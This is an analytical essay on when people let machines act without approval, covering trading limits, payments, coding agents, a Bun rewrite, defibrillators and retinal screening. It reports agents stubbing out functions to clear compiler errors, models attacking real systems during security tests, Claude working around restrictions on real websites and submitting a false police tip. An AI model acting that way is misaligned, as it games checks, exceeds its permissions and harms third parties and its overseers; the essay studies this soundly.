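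In July 2012 Knight prepared its router for a new NYSE programme for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and no one checked the work.

From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession and could not detect that it had already filled the parent order.

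Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This left the old code on those servers too, and they began to make the same mistake.

In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight had unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold $3.15 billion of others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

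The exchanges could read the millions of orders that the router sent, and they handled them correctly. But another part of Knight's system had recorded that earlier orders had already traded the required number of shares, and it didn't pass this information on to the router.

A person could easily have reviewed the 212 parent orders and would have found nothing wrong with them. Reviewing the child orders would have exposed the fault within seconds, but the router was built to send orders faster than a person can review them. Knight did have employees on the loop. Senior staff noticed large positions building up as the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when volume was high.

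### Limits in place of approval

Regulators responded to both disasters with automatic limits, and nobody went back to approving each order. The most important American one is the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010. It has three main parts:

- **Limits before the trade.** A broker's systems must block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a set limit on credit or capital. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.
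- **Written procedures.** The broker must document its controls and keep the description on file.
- **Yearly review.** The broker must test whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. At the average rate Knight was building up positions, it would have passed that limit in less than a second. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

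Circuit breakers apply across the market. A month after the Flash Crash, the SEC approved a trial that paused trading in a large company's stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. A later system also blocks trades outside a moving price band, which prevents a share from selling for a penny. A separate set of breakers halts all share trading after a very large fall in the market. None of these had tripped in the Flash Crash, and regulators later lowered the first threshold from a 10 percent fall to 7 percent. These breakers halted trading four times in March 2020.

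A kill switch lets a firm or an exchange cancel all of a trader's open orders and block new ones. Since 2018, the European Union has required firms that use trading algorithms to have one. It only helps if somebody knows when to use it, and the SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a broken system.

American futures regulators did not go as far. The CFTC proposed a detailed rule for automated trading in 2015. *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Proposed Rule on Automated Trading* reports that machines already did more than 70 percent of futures trading at the time. The agency withdrew the proposal in 2020 (*Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*).

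Under these rules, people set limits on how much a machine may lose and how far it may move a price, and software enforces them. A program can decide every order on its own while having very little freedom overall. This makes it easier to delegate authority even to a program that makes poor decisions, because the worst case no longer depends on the quality of those decisions.

### Why software declines cards but people read laundering alerts

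When someone pays by card, software at the bank that issued the card checks whether the customer has enough money or credit and estimates the chance of fraud. It then approves or declines the payment while the customer waits, without any employee seeing the payment.

The first check is exact, but the second is a guess about whether the payment is fraudulent. Fraud is rare, so even with good software, most of the payments declined as fraudulent may be honest.

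Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the software declines 80 percent of fraudulent payments and 0.3 percent of honest ones. Only about one in five of its declines will be correct.

The credit-limit check has a much clearer signal than the fraud check, but the bank lets software act on both. The checks are otherwise very similar, with the same customer at the same till and the same few seconds to decide, so the comparison could count against even the weak version of the hypothesis. The order of adoption fits the hypothesis a little better, because banks were checking credit limits by computer in the 1970s, while fraud-scoring software spread only in the 1990s. But before then, banks had no good software for the fraud check.

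Money laundering, the hiding of where criminal money came from, leaves traces in equally exact records. Monitoring software searches these records for suspicious patterns, such as a series of cash deposits just below the amount a bank must report. When it finds one, it raises an alert, and an investigator usually decides whether to send the authorities a suspicious activity report.

A pattern of deposits doesn't prove money laundering, because an honest shop with steady takings might make similar ones. Banks may also never learn whether an alert was right, since the authorities can use a report without telling the bank. A card-fraud team usually finds out within weeks, when cardholders complain about payments they didn't make.

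American banks have another reporting duty that helps separate the possible causes. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not anything looks suspicious. Software can find these transactions and prepare most of the report, though staff often check the customer's details.

| Decision | Is the category clear? | Time to decide | Legal duty to report? | Who mainly decides? |
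|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline for lack of funds | Yes | Seconds | No | Software |
| Decline for suspected fraud | No | Seconds | No | Software |
| Report cash over $10,000 | Yes | 15 days | Yes | Software |
| Report suspicious activity | No | Usually 30 days | Yes | An investigator |

Investigators remain where the category is unclear and there is also time to look. Neither a legal duty nor an unclear category is enough on its own to keep a person in charge, because cash reports are compulsory and suspected card fraud is unclear, yet both are handled without human review. Consistent with this, the US Congress told the Treasury in 2020 to create streamlined, including automated, ways to file "noncomplex categories" of suspicious activity reports.

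Card payment decisions are probably more automated than money-laundering alerts partly because they are easier to reverse. When a card payment is declined, the customer can often confirm it by text message and try again. But a customer named in a suspicious activity report can't correct it, because the law forbids the bank from revealing that the report exists. The bank may also close the account, and the customer may never learn why.

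Some invented numbers show how these differences can outweigh precision. Suppose wrongly declining a card payment costs the bank $10 in annoyance, a review costs $3, and waiting for the review loses $100 if the payment is fraudulent. At 20 percent precision, the average loss is $8 without review and $23 with it, so the software should act alone. For a money-laundering alert, suppose a wrongful report and the account closure that may follow cost $500, a review costs $30, and waiting costs nothing. At 5 percent precision, the average loss is $475 without review and $30 with it. Even at 90 percent precision, review would be cheaper, at $30 against $50.

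Banks also use software to dismiss the weakest alerts, and by 2025 suppliers such as Nasdaq Verafin were selling AI agents that investigate alerts and write up their reasons. An investigator who only signs those write-ups would still formally be making the decision, even though the agent had in effect already made it.

### Agents that shop and trade

An AI agent that buys something for a customer sends the same payment message a person would. But the bank now has to know whether the customer wanted this agent to buy this thing, and a conventional payment message has no field for that.

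Card networks are trying to add one. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) describes their approach, which replaces the card number with a token that works only under certain conditions. A token can be limited, for instance, to one agent, a maximum amount, certain shops or a set period. If an agent with a $200 token for shoes tries to spend $900 on a phone, software can decline the payment without inferring what the customer wanted.

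Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, handles the same problem with signed instructions. If the customer is present, they approve the exact basket and price. If not, they sign a mandate in advance stating what the agent may buy and at what price, such as two concert tickets for up to $300 as soon as they go on sale. The agent can then pay without asking again.

These tools come close to testing the hypothesis, since engineers are deliberately making the signal clearer. If an unclear signal were the main obstacle, people should start delegating purchases, but so far they are hesitating. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that shoppers still want to confirm purchases themselves. *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, who expects people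 to gain confidence by using agents rather than to hand over unrestricted purchasing authority.

It is too early to count this against the hypothesis, because most shoppers have had little chance to try the new tools. They may also hold back because no token can ensure that an agent buys something they like. A $200 limit on shoes prevents the agent from buying a phone, but it can still buy shoes the shopper dislikes.

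Agents might make payments autonomously for companies before they do for consumers. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that bookkeeping keeps business payments manual, even though the amounts are exact. A company that has approved an invoice has already decided what to pay, to whom and how much, so an agent would have much less to guess than one choosing shoes for a consumer.

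AI companies have set their own limits, which seem to depend on whether an action can be undone. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it trained the model to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. A transfer is at least as easy for a computer to read as a purchase. But a shopper can return the goods or dispute the card payment, while money transferred to the wrong person may be impossible to recover.

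Agents that trade shares face fewer obstacles, because American stock market rules don't require a person to approve their orders. Rule 15c3-5 makes the broker responsible for every order it sends to the market, whether a customer, a conventional program or a language model chose it. An agent can therefore trade shares without confirmation if its owner and a broker allow it, subject to the same limits on credit, price and size as other orders.

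## Software agents

It is hard to tell whether people gave coding agents autonomy because computers can read code exactly or because bad code is easy to undo. An AI agent that buys the wrong shoes has already spent the customer's money, whereas one that writes a faulty line of code has usually changed only a working copy of the program, which doesn't affect users until someone puts it into service. Programmers have worked on such copies for decades and keep a history of every change so that they can undo one another's mistakes.

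### From a request to a release

A coding agent combines an AI model with an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions. The model can only produce text, so to open a file, it writes a tool call that names the file. The program then opens the file and adds its contents to the text the model reads next.

Suppose a programmer tells an agent that an online shop ignores the second of two discount codes. A customer with codes for 10 and 20 percent off pays $90 for a $100 order.

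1. The agent searches the project for code that deals with discounts and reads the files it finds.
2. It edits the function that calculates the price.
3. It runs the project's tests, which are small programs that compare the code's results with answers someone has written down.
4. A test fails. The error message reports a price of $70 where the test expected $72.
5. The agent works out that it added the two discounts together instead of applying one after the other. It edits the function again and reruns the tests.

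The loop continues until the tests pass, the agent stops to ask something, or the user interrupts. A person may have to approve the work at three stages:

| Stage | What the person approves | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Command | One action, such as running a program or deleting a file | Easy in a working copy, sometimes impossible on a live system |
| Merge | Adding the finished change to the project's main version | Easy, because the project keeps its history |
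| Deployment | Putting the new version into service | The old version can return, but emails and charges have already gone out |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve every action by default. Under full auto-approval it acts without asking, so the user supervises commands (on the loop) instead of approving each one (in the loop).

A programmer who stops approving commands but still reads every change before merging it has delegated fairly little, as long as the commands can't affect anything outside the working copy. If a command can delete a customer database, reviewing changes before the merge won't prevent the deletion.

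### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how much freedom people give agents. It draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the service that lets other companies build products on Claude. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine only individual calls and their immediate context, not whole jobs. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but almost everyone there is programming.

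Anthropic's researchers had Claude label the conversations instead of reading them themselves, to protect customers' privacy. Claude judged whether a person was involved in each call and whether anyone could undo the action, and it scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tool calls in software engineering | Nearly 50% |
| Tool calls with at least one apparent safeguard | 80% |
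| Tool calls with a person apparently in the loop | 73% |
| Tool calls that seemed irreversible | 0.8% |
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% for new users, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupted | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |

No other field accounted for more than a few percent of the calls, so software came first, as the hypothesis predicts. But counting calls exaggerates the lead, because coding jobs take many steps. If coding jobs took 20 calls each and other jobs took five, coding could make up half of all calls but only a fifth of all jobs. Programmers also built these agents and would naturally have tried them on their own work first, even if its target signal had been ambiguous.

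Anthropic's figure of 73 percent covers calls where a person was in the loop "in some way", which need not mean that the person approved the action. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. So at least a quarter of the calls, or roughly 270,000, probably had no human involvement that Claude could detect. Some customers may have checked the results later, in parts of their systems that Anthropic cannot observe.

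Only about 8,000 calls seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This doesn't establish that people hold agents back from actions they can't undo, because most steps in any job are harmless. An agent that reads 50 files and then sends one email has taken an irreversible action, even though that action is only about 2 percent of its calls.

The rise in auto-approval is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. A programmer's code is as exact in the first session as in the 750th, yet the share of sessions in which the agent runs without approval doubles. Anthropic suggests that trust builds gradually and that some users are changing a default they never liked. A third possibility is that cautious people give up on the tool early, so the remaining users were more willing to delegate from the start.

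Experienced users also interrupt more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are still watching. That is plausible, since someone who approves each step can reject a bad one and has little need to interrupt. But the rate could also rise because experienced users set harder tasks, or because an unchecked agent goes further wrong before anyone stops it. Interruptions in 9 percent of turns show that these users watch some of the time, but not how many mistakes go unnoticed in the other 91 percent.

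Another result counts against the strong version of the hypothesis. Humans had some involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. If people delegated the clearest tasks first, the simple edits should have had less supervision. Anthropic's main explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. In terms of the rule for acting without review, the burden of review grew faster than the expected harm. Another possible explanation is that experienced users, who delegate more anyway, do most of the complex work.

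Anthropic gives examples of groups of calls that scored high on either risk or autonomy:

| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a computer system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
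| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |

A patient's record is about as easy for a computer to find as a meeting in a calendar, but the agents that retrieved records acted far less independently. Stakes seem to explain the difference better than the clarity of the target does. The evidence is thin, though, because Anthropic chose these examples for their extreme scores, and a low autonomy score means only that the agent was following explicit instructions, not that someone had refused it more freedom. Some of the trades and other actions may also have been simulations.

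These figures all come from one company's customers between late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude's labels are better for comparing actions than for measuring any one of them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells agents, and it concludes from the study that regulators should not require a person to approve every action.

### Able to do more than people allow

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in one turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell slightly, as the number of users doubled and people returned to work from the holidays.

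The rise was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic argues that if people had been delegating as much as the models could handle, each better model should have brought a sudden increase. It concludes that existing models could work more independently than people let them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments. All three companies would profit if people delegated more to the models.

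A smooth curve is weak evidence of a gap, because users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do. If they discover it at different times, a sudden improvement in capability will produce a gradual rise in use.

Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But this would also happen without a gap if people were simply giving a better tool more freedom.

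Anthropic also compares its data with a test by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing this figure directly with 45 minutes, because five hours is how long a person would need and 45 minutes is how long the machine ran. An agent might do five hours of human work in half an hour.

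A success rate of 50 percent is also a poor reason to stop checking, because a programmer who merged everything would accept failed work half the time. To show that permission lags behind capability, one would have to find tasks that agents complete reliably enough to satisfy the people in charge, who still insist on approving each step.

People have since begun using agents much more heavily. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, up to April 2026. It reports that users average 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of GitHub projects with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that agents within the company "delegate hours of work to other agents". When agents delegate, a person who approves the original request may never see most of the steps that follow.

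### What a passing test leaves open

A computer can read code exactly and test a change within seconds, but neither the code nor the test shows whether the change is the one somebody wanted.

In the online shop example, the test required a price of $72 because its author assumed that the second discount applies to the reduced price. If the shop advertised 30 percent off with both codes, the right price was $70, and the agent's first attempt was correct. The agent could find out which price was right only by reading the advertisements or asking the owner.

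The reasons agents stop suggest that the target is often ambiguous. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code. When Claude stopped by itself, 35 percent of the time it was offering the user a choice between approaches, and another 13 percent of the time it was asking about a vague or incomplete request. So almost half of these stops concerned what the user wanted. When people interrupted Claude, the most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 5 percent of interruptions, they had changed their minds about what they wanted, so a test written beforehand could not have covered the new goal.

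Benchmarks remove most of this uncertainty because each problem is clearly described and comes with tests that determine whether a solution works. Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, reports that the best models solved about a third of the problems on one standard coding benchmark in mid-2024 and roughly 95 percent two years later. It cautions that clearly described problems are easier than ambiguous requests in large, undocumented systems.

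METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) examined whether code that passes a project's tests is also good enough to merge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests in 38 percent of attempts, but METR's reviewers found none that could have been merged as it stood. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

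METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written solutions they reviewed, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the estimate accounts for maintainers also rejecting some human solutions.

Both studies used models that are now old, so the share of agents' work that maintainers reject may have fallen a lot. Not every rejection shows that the agent misunderstood someone's intention. A project could write down its formatting rules and have software enforce them, which would turn that part of the maintainer's judgment into another test. It is much harder to write a test for whether a feature belongs in the project.

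Where maintainers would still reject half of the changes that pass the tests, it is reasonable to have a person approve merges, even though that person no longer approves commands. In these cases, a clear signal from the tests is not enough to remove the need for human approval. Anthropic says in a footnote that software is easier to test and review than work in law, medicine or finance, so trust in agents may grow more slowly in those fields.

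### Half a million lines in 11 days

Sometimes the intention is almost entirely written down. Bun is a widely used program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised the translation of 535,496 lines in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release Claude model. Willison (2026), an outside developer, inspected his copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it was already running on the Rust version of Bun.

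The new program had to behave like the old one, so the old code described the goal exactly. Bun also had about 60,000 tests, which did not depend on the language Bun was written in.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. One copy wrote the code, two looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice.

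Nobody could have approved this work line by line. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 35 days to read the million new lines, more than three times as long as the project took.

Sumner responded to trouble by changing the agents' instructions or their environment. Two minutes into the main run, some agents used commands that hid or discarded the others' unfinished work, so he banned those commands and gave the agents four separate working copies. Later, when tests used up the machine's memory and disk space, he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system cap what each could use, much as brokers cap their trading programs.

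Clear error messages did not always lead to good work. The compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, reported about 16,000 errors in the first complete version. Some agents, told to get everything to compile, replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which removed the errors but left the functions doing nothing. Sumner noticed long comments justifying such workarounds and told the reviewing agents to reject them.

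The tests were harder to pass. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23, and eventually every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and then "pressed the merge button" himself. He still wasn't confident enough to release the new version. Claude Code began using it about a month later.

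A person kept control of the merge and the release, even though the project's target was about as clear as targets in software get. This is only a modest problem for the hypothesis, because approving the merge took a single decision after 11 days of mostly unsupervised edits. Even a small chance of breaking a program with 22 million downloads a month would justify that much review.

Sumner's caution was also justified, because the translation introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. In Zig, the code inside this kind of check always runs, but in Rust the corresponding check is removed from the released version. That removed an important step, so the released version failed even though the developers' version worked. Another fault came from a temporary number that nobody replaced, which cut the number of long file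 names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

Nineteen faults is a good result for a program of this size, and the new version fixes 128 older bugs. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to do the same work. The savings would have been tempting even with much less complete tests, and in that case the people in charge might have accepted more faults to save time.

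Bun's developers still review smaller changes too. A program now feeds random input to parts of Bun around the clock and sends any failure to Claude, which reproduces the bug and proposes a fix. The signal is very clear, since the failure either recurs or it doesn't, but people review every proposal. There have been only about 15, so the reviews take almost no time. If the program found 15 bugs an hour, the developers might well stop reviewing every one.

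### Who steers at Google DeepMind

In everyday programming at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, AI was completing 91.3 percent of code changes by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9 percent of the changes submitted for merging counted as fully autonomous. In the rest, people still set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts by hand.

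These numbers measure how much people steered the agent, which is related to how much they permitted it to do but is not the same. DeepMind counted a change as fully autonomous if a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. A change would therefore count even if an engineer gave one instruction and carefully inspected the result before merging it. If someone gave five instructions, let the agent run every command unchecked and merged the result without reading it, the change would fall into the 88.1 percent, although that person had delegated far more.

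The figures show that an agent needs more than exact text to work by itself. All of these changes were code that a computer could read perfectly, yet people stayed involved in about seven out of eight. Either the models could not finish the work unaided, or the engineers had not said clearly enough what they wanted, or they preferred to stay involved. Comparing kinds of change would help separate these explanations. If the autonomous changes were mostly routine updates with thorough tests, and the others were mostly new features or experiments, the weak version of the hypothesis would gain some support.

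Human review is also common elsewhere at Google. The Decoder reports that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and that human developers review it. Review becomes harder as the amount of code grows. Boonstra (2026), a Google engineer, writes that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it, and describes an enormous code change that resulted from several days' work on a new feature.

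The companies disagree about how much AI speeds up their research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and said that humans remain involved even as some parts become automated. A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The effect seems larger at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment which found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that the speedup was probably mostly due to AI.

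A laboratory can speed up its work while people keep final approval, since an engineer who directs several agents gets more done than one who writes code by hand. But the faster the work goes, the more progress a laboratory loses each time an agent waits for a person. Competition would then push laboratories to drop approvals even if the signals in their code did not change.

### Agents on real websites

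An agent that runs commands can often reach the internet, where there is no working copy to restore. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

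The testers had let the models attack without approval because they thought the targets were part of an exercise and a wrong action would do almost no harm. They were mistaken about which systems the models could reach. A real server answers a command in much the same form as a simulated one, so the models could read the replies correctly while attacking a system they had no right to touch.

Anthropic later used a transcript from one incident to test whether a clearer signal would have prevented this. Its researchers altered the text to make it more obvious that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. So better identification can fail to help if the agent continues its task regardless. Anthropic adds that the models kept to the exercises they had been given, hid nothing and in some cases tried to stop.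 It considers similar offensive actions unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Anthropic reported more incidents in October 2026, and these went beyond attack exercises. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

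Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

An online form gives a clear signal in the narrow sense that each box has a label and the site confirms receipt. But nothing on the form shows whether an agent is allowed to submit it. Someone who approved each action would probably have spotted the mistake immediately, because a person knows not to send test data to a police tip line.

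These incidents are poor evidence of where people choose to delegate, since no one had given Claude permission to contact the police. They do show that permission to use a broad tool, such as a web browser, covers far more actions than the person granting it is likely to imagine. Permission to edit files in one folder is much easier to understand in advance.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did not go back to approving every command, and an agent can presumably still run any number of them inside a closed test environment.

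## Tests from medicine, roads and public decisions

A hypothesis usually fits the cases that suggested it, so a fairer test comes from fields that weren't used to form it. Doctors, taxi companies and welfare offices have let machines make serious decisions about people.

### A shock without a doctor

An automated external defibrillator is the box on an airport wall that lets a bystander treat a cardiac arrest. In some arrests the heart quivers instead of pumping (ventricular fibrillation), and an electric shock can restore a normal beat. In others the heart has no electrical activity, and a shock doesn't help. The bystander sticks two pads that pick up the heart's electrical signal to the patient's chest. Software classifies the rhythm and either allows or blocks a shock.

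Most automated external defibrillators ask a bystander to press a button to give the shock. The software decides whether to allow it, since the button works only if the software has found a heart rhythm to treat, and few bystanders can read a rhythm themselves. The bystander's job is to check that nobody is touching the patient. Fully automatic models give a warning and then deliver the shock without a button press. Both kinds use the same signal, so the button's purpose is to protect people nearby and is unrelated to how clear the rhythm is.

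Ambulance crews began using automated external defibrillators in the 1980s, and Americans have been able to buy one without a prescription since 2004. Implanted defibrillators are even more autonomous. Surgeons first implanted one in a patient in 1980, and American regulators approved the device in 1985. It shocks the heart whenever it detects a dangerous rhythm, without anyone's approval. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* argues that doctors should set up external machines for hospital patients in the same way, deciding beforehand when and how the device will react.

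Medical researchers call the hit rate "sensitivity". "Specificity" is the share of non-targets that a machine correctly leaves alone, so a specificity of 99 percent means a false alarm rate of 1 percent. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* checked 3,144 decisions that defibrillators made during 285 real cardiac arrests. Sensitivity was 94.9 percent, and specificity was between 99.3 and 100 percent, depending on the rhythm. The true sensitivity may be lower, because the study included only patients for whom the machine advised a shock at its first analysis, and so left out anyone whose rhythm it missed at the start.

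*Automated external defibrillator*, a study of 1,600 recordings of children's heart rhythms, reports a similar result. The software missed 9 of 85 rhythms that needed a shock and wrongly advised one for 3 of 1,515 that did not, so its precision was 96 percent. It recognised 71 of 73 recordings of ordinary ventricular fibrillation, but only 3 of 6 in which the fibrillation was so faint that it could be mistaken for a flat line. In doubtful cases the software tends not to advise a shock, which is reasonable because it will analyse the rhythm again a couple of minutes later.

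The signal is this clear partly because rescuers pause chest compressions, which keep blood moving but disturb the recording. *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* explains that rescuers stop every two minutes so the machine can read a clean rhythm, even though each pause makes the shock less likely to work and the patient less likely to survive. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* reports that one manufacturer's software had a sensitivity of 98.6 percent on clean recordings but detected only about 72 percent of ventricular fibrillation during compressions. Filtering out the noise raised the detection rate to about 94 percent.

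This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis. Rescuers accept a real loss to the patient to give the machine a clearer signal. They would be unlikely to do this if the machine's decisions were just as trustworthy without it.

But defibrillators also fit the explanation based on speed. Without treatment, a patient's chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percent each minute, and an airport rarely has anyone who can read the rhythm. In hospitals, trained staff often use manual defibrillators and judge the rhythm themselves. The heart's signal is the same in both places, so the hypothesis can't explain why the machine decides in airports and a person often decides in hospitals, but the presence of a qualified reviewer can.

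### Photographs of the retina

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Regular screening prevents 95 percent of the resulting loss of sight, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, but there are too few eye specialists and many patients never see one.

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis by itself. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. The software makes the diagnosis "without human oversight", according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*.

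The FDA based its decision on a trial with 900 diabetic patients who had no known retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* compared the software's answers with those of a specialist reading centre, which had wider photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina. Sensitivity was 87.2 percent and specificity 90.7 percent. The software obtained usable images from 96.1 percent of patients.

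These results are much weaker than a defibrillator's. The software missed about one in eight patients with the disease and wrongly flagged one in eleven without it. Almost 24 percent of the patients had the disease. At that rate, about a quarter of the referrals would be unnecessary, and about 4 percent of those told to come back in a year would already have the disease.

The FDA could accept this because both kinds of mistake are fairly mild. Before any treatment, a specialist examines everyone the software refers. Nobody reviews the negative results, but the disease usually progresses slowly, and the next test may catch it. The manufacturer has also agreed to accept liability, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an exceptional arrangement. A clinic that would hesitate to rely on the software can therefore pass part of the liability for a wrong answer to the manufacturer.

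The FDA cleared a second system, EyeArt, in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of the AEYE-DS system, with over 1,200 patients in total. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

Regulators have been much slower to let AI read other medical images alone. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, but nearly all the radiology programs assisted a doctor, for instance by outlining a suspicious spot or moving an urgent scan to the top of the list. The European Union went a little further in 2022, when a program called ChestLink received approval to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist. It may do so only for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and a person reads the rest.

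One explanation supports the hypothesis. The eye software is used to answer a single question, whereas a chest X-ray may show pneumonia, a broken rib or an early tumour, and a program that looks for one of these can miss another. Letting ChestLink handle only the clearly normal X-rays also fits the hypothesis, since it automates the least ambiguous cases first.

Breast screening fits the pattern less well. It also involves mainly one question, but in MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. AI sorted the mammograms by risk so that one radiologist instead of two could read most of them. This reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 percent, and screening with AI detected more cancers.

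The low base rate may be part of the reason, since screening finds cancer in only about 5 of every 1,000 women. At the eye software's error rates, more than 95 percent of positive results would be wrong, although real mammography software can use a stricter threshold. A missed cancer is also more dangerous than a missed year of eye treatment. And breast-screening centres already employ radiologists, while many of the clinics that bought the eye software had nobody to read the photographs. Without an unsupervised machine, their patients would often not have been screened at all.

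### Taxis among pedestrians

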